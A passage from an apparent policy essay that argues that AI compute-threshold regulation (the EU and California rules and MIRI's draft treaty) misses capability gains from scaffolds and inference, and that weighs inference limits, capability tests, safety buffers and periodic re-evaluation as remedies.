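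The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is becoming outdated. Erben and colleagues recommended using such thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because the capability that a given number of operations produces soon changes. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass that threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would keep the list of models short, but it would also exempt models that become more capable each year through better training methods and scaffolds.

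Ord notes that regulators could switch to capability thresholds under the EU's law but not under California's. The total compute California counts includes fine-tuning, as a reader pointed out in a discussion of MIRI's proposed thresholds, but not inference by users. A powerful scaffold would therefore bring no new duties under California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a company well below it.

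Scher and colleagues' draft treaty goes much further because it aims to prevent anyone from building an AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would require governments to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. With 16 H100s, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would take about two years. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much training a dangerous system needs, so it proposes limits well below the computation used to train today's leading models.

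The treaty's drafters don't assume that a cap would be enough. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes restrictions on research into more efficient chips, training spread across many locations, and methods that greatly improve general-purpose models or make them much cheaper to train. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. These measures directly address the threefold annual saving. The drafters admit that they would be hard to enforce and would restrict a good deal of legitimate science, but without them a cap would limit capability much less within a few years.

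The draft treaty is weaker on frozen-weight methods. Its research restrictions cover work that advances general AI capabilities towards superintelligence, which might include a powerful general scaffold. But the examples in the summary concern training and hardware, and the treaty deliberately lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues say that a discovery allowing much better use of inference would be a major risk to the agreement. They also say that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already exists, governments will have to control inference as well. They wrote this in November 2025. The existence of such a model is harder to dismiss as a remote possibility after a year in which models learned to break into a hardened simulated network without help.

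### Limits on inference, tests and repeated checks

Limiting inference would close the most obvious gap but would be hard to do well. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together, while inference can be spread over many smaller sites. Everyone who uses a chatbot is running inference, so a regulator would have to distinguish dangerous searches from ordinary use. Some searches, such as the circle-packing run and the attacks on the simulated network, use so little compute that a limit low enough to catch them would also affect many harmless users. Inference limits make more sense for a few exceptionally capable models in monitored facilities than as a general rule.

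Capability tests avoid the need to infer what a model can do from the number of operations used to train it. Ord suggests basing thresholds on tests that assume a large inference budget. Such a test should use the best available scaffold, tools and notes, and try several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, a user with a larger one could probably do better. If the score has levelled off, another scaffold might still raise it, so a reassuring result should carry less weight than an alarming one.

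The main objection to relying on tests alone is that they come too late. MIRI argues that nobody can measure a model's capabilities until after training, when a dangerous model would already exist and somebody could steal or release it. A training cap applies beforehand, so it works better to combine the two, using the cap to limit which models developers may build and test results to decide what anyone may do with them.

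Davidson and colleagues' safety buffer can be added to either. If regulators believe that plain models become dangerous at 10²⁵ operations and that later scaffolds could bring a gain of 10, they would set the limit at 10²⁴. The size of the buffer is hard to choose because published gains range from nothing to several thousand depending on the task. A buffer based on the typical gain would be too small for the tasks on which frozen-weight methods work best, so regulators would do better to base it on the gains on the dangerous tasks.

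Periodic re-evaluation deals with scaffolds nobody had thought of at release. The draft treaty provides for a review conference every three years, which would be slow if training costs kept falling threefold a year, since they would fall 27-fold between conferences. But the treaty's technical body could test new models and update the thresholds at other times, and its director could make emergency changes lasting up to 30 days. The EU's duty of continuous assessment is better suited to scaffolds, which can appear at any time. A sensible rule would also require a new test after events such as the release of a much stronger scaffold or a steep fall in the price of inference.

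Re-evaluation only helps if somebody can act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict access or add safeguards when a new test reveals a problem. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them, and everyone with a copy can use later improvements in scaffolds. Developers deciding whether to release weights therefore have to allow for years of improvements that testers can't yet try.
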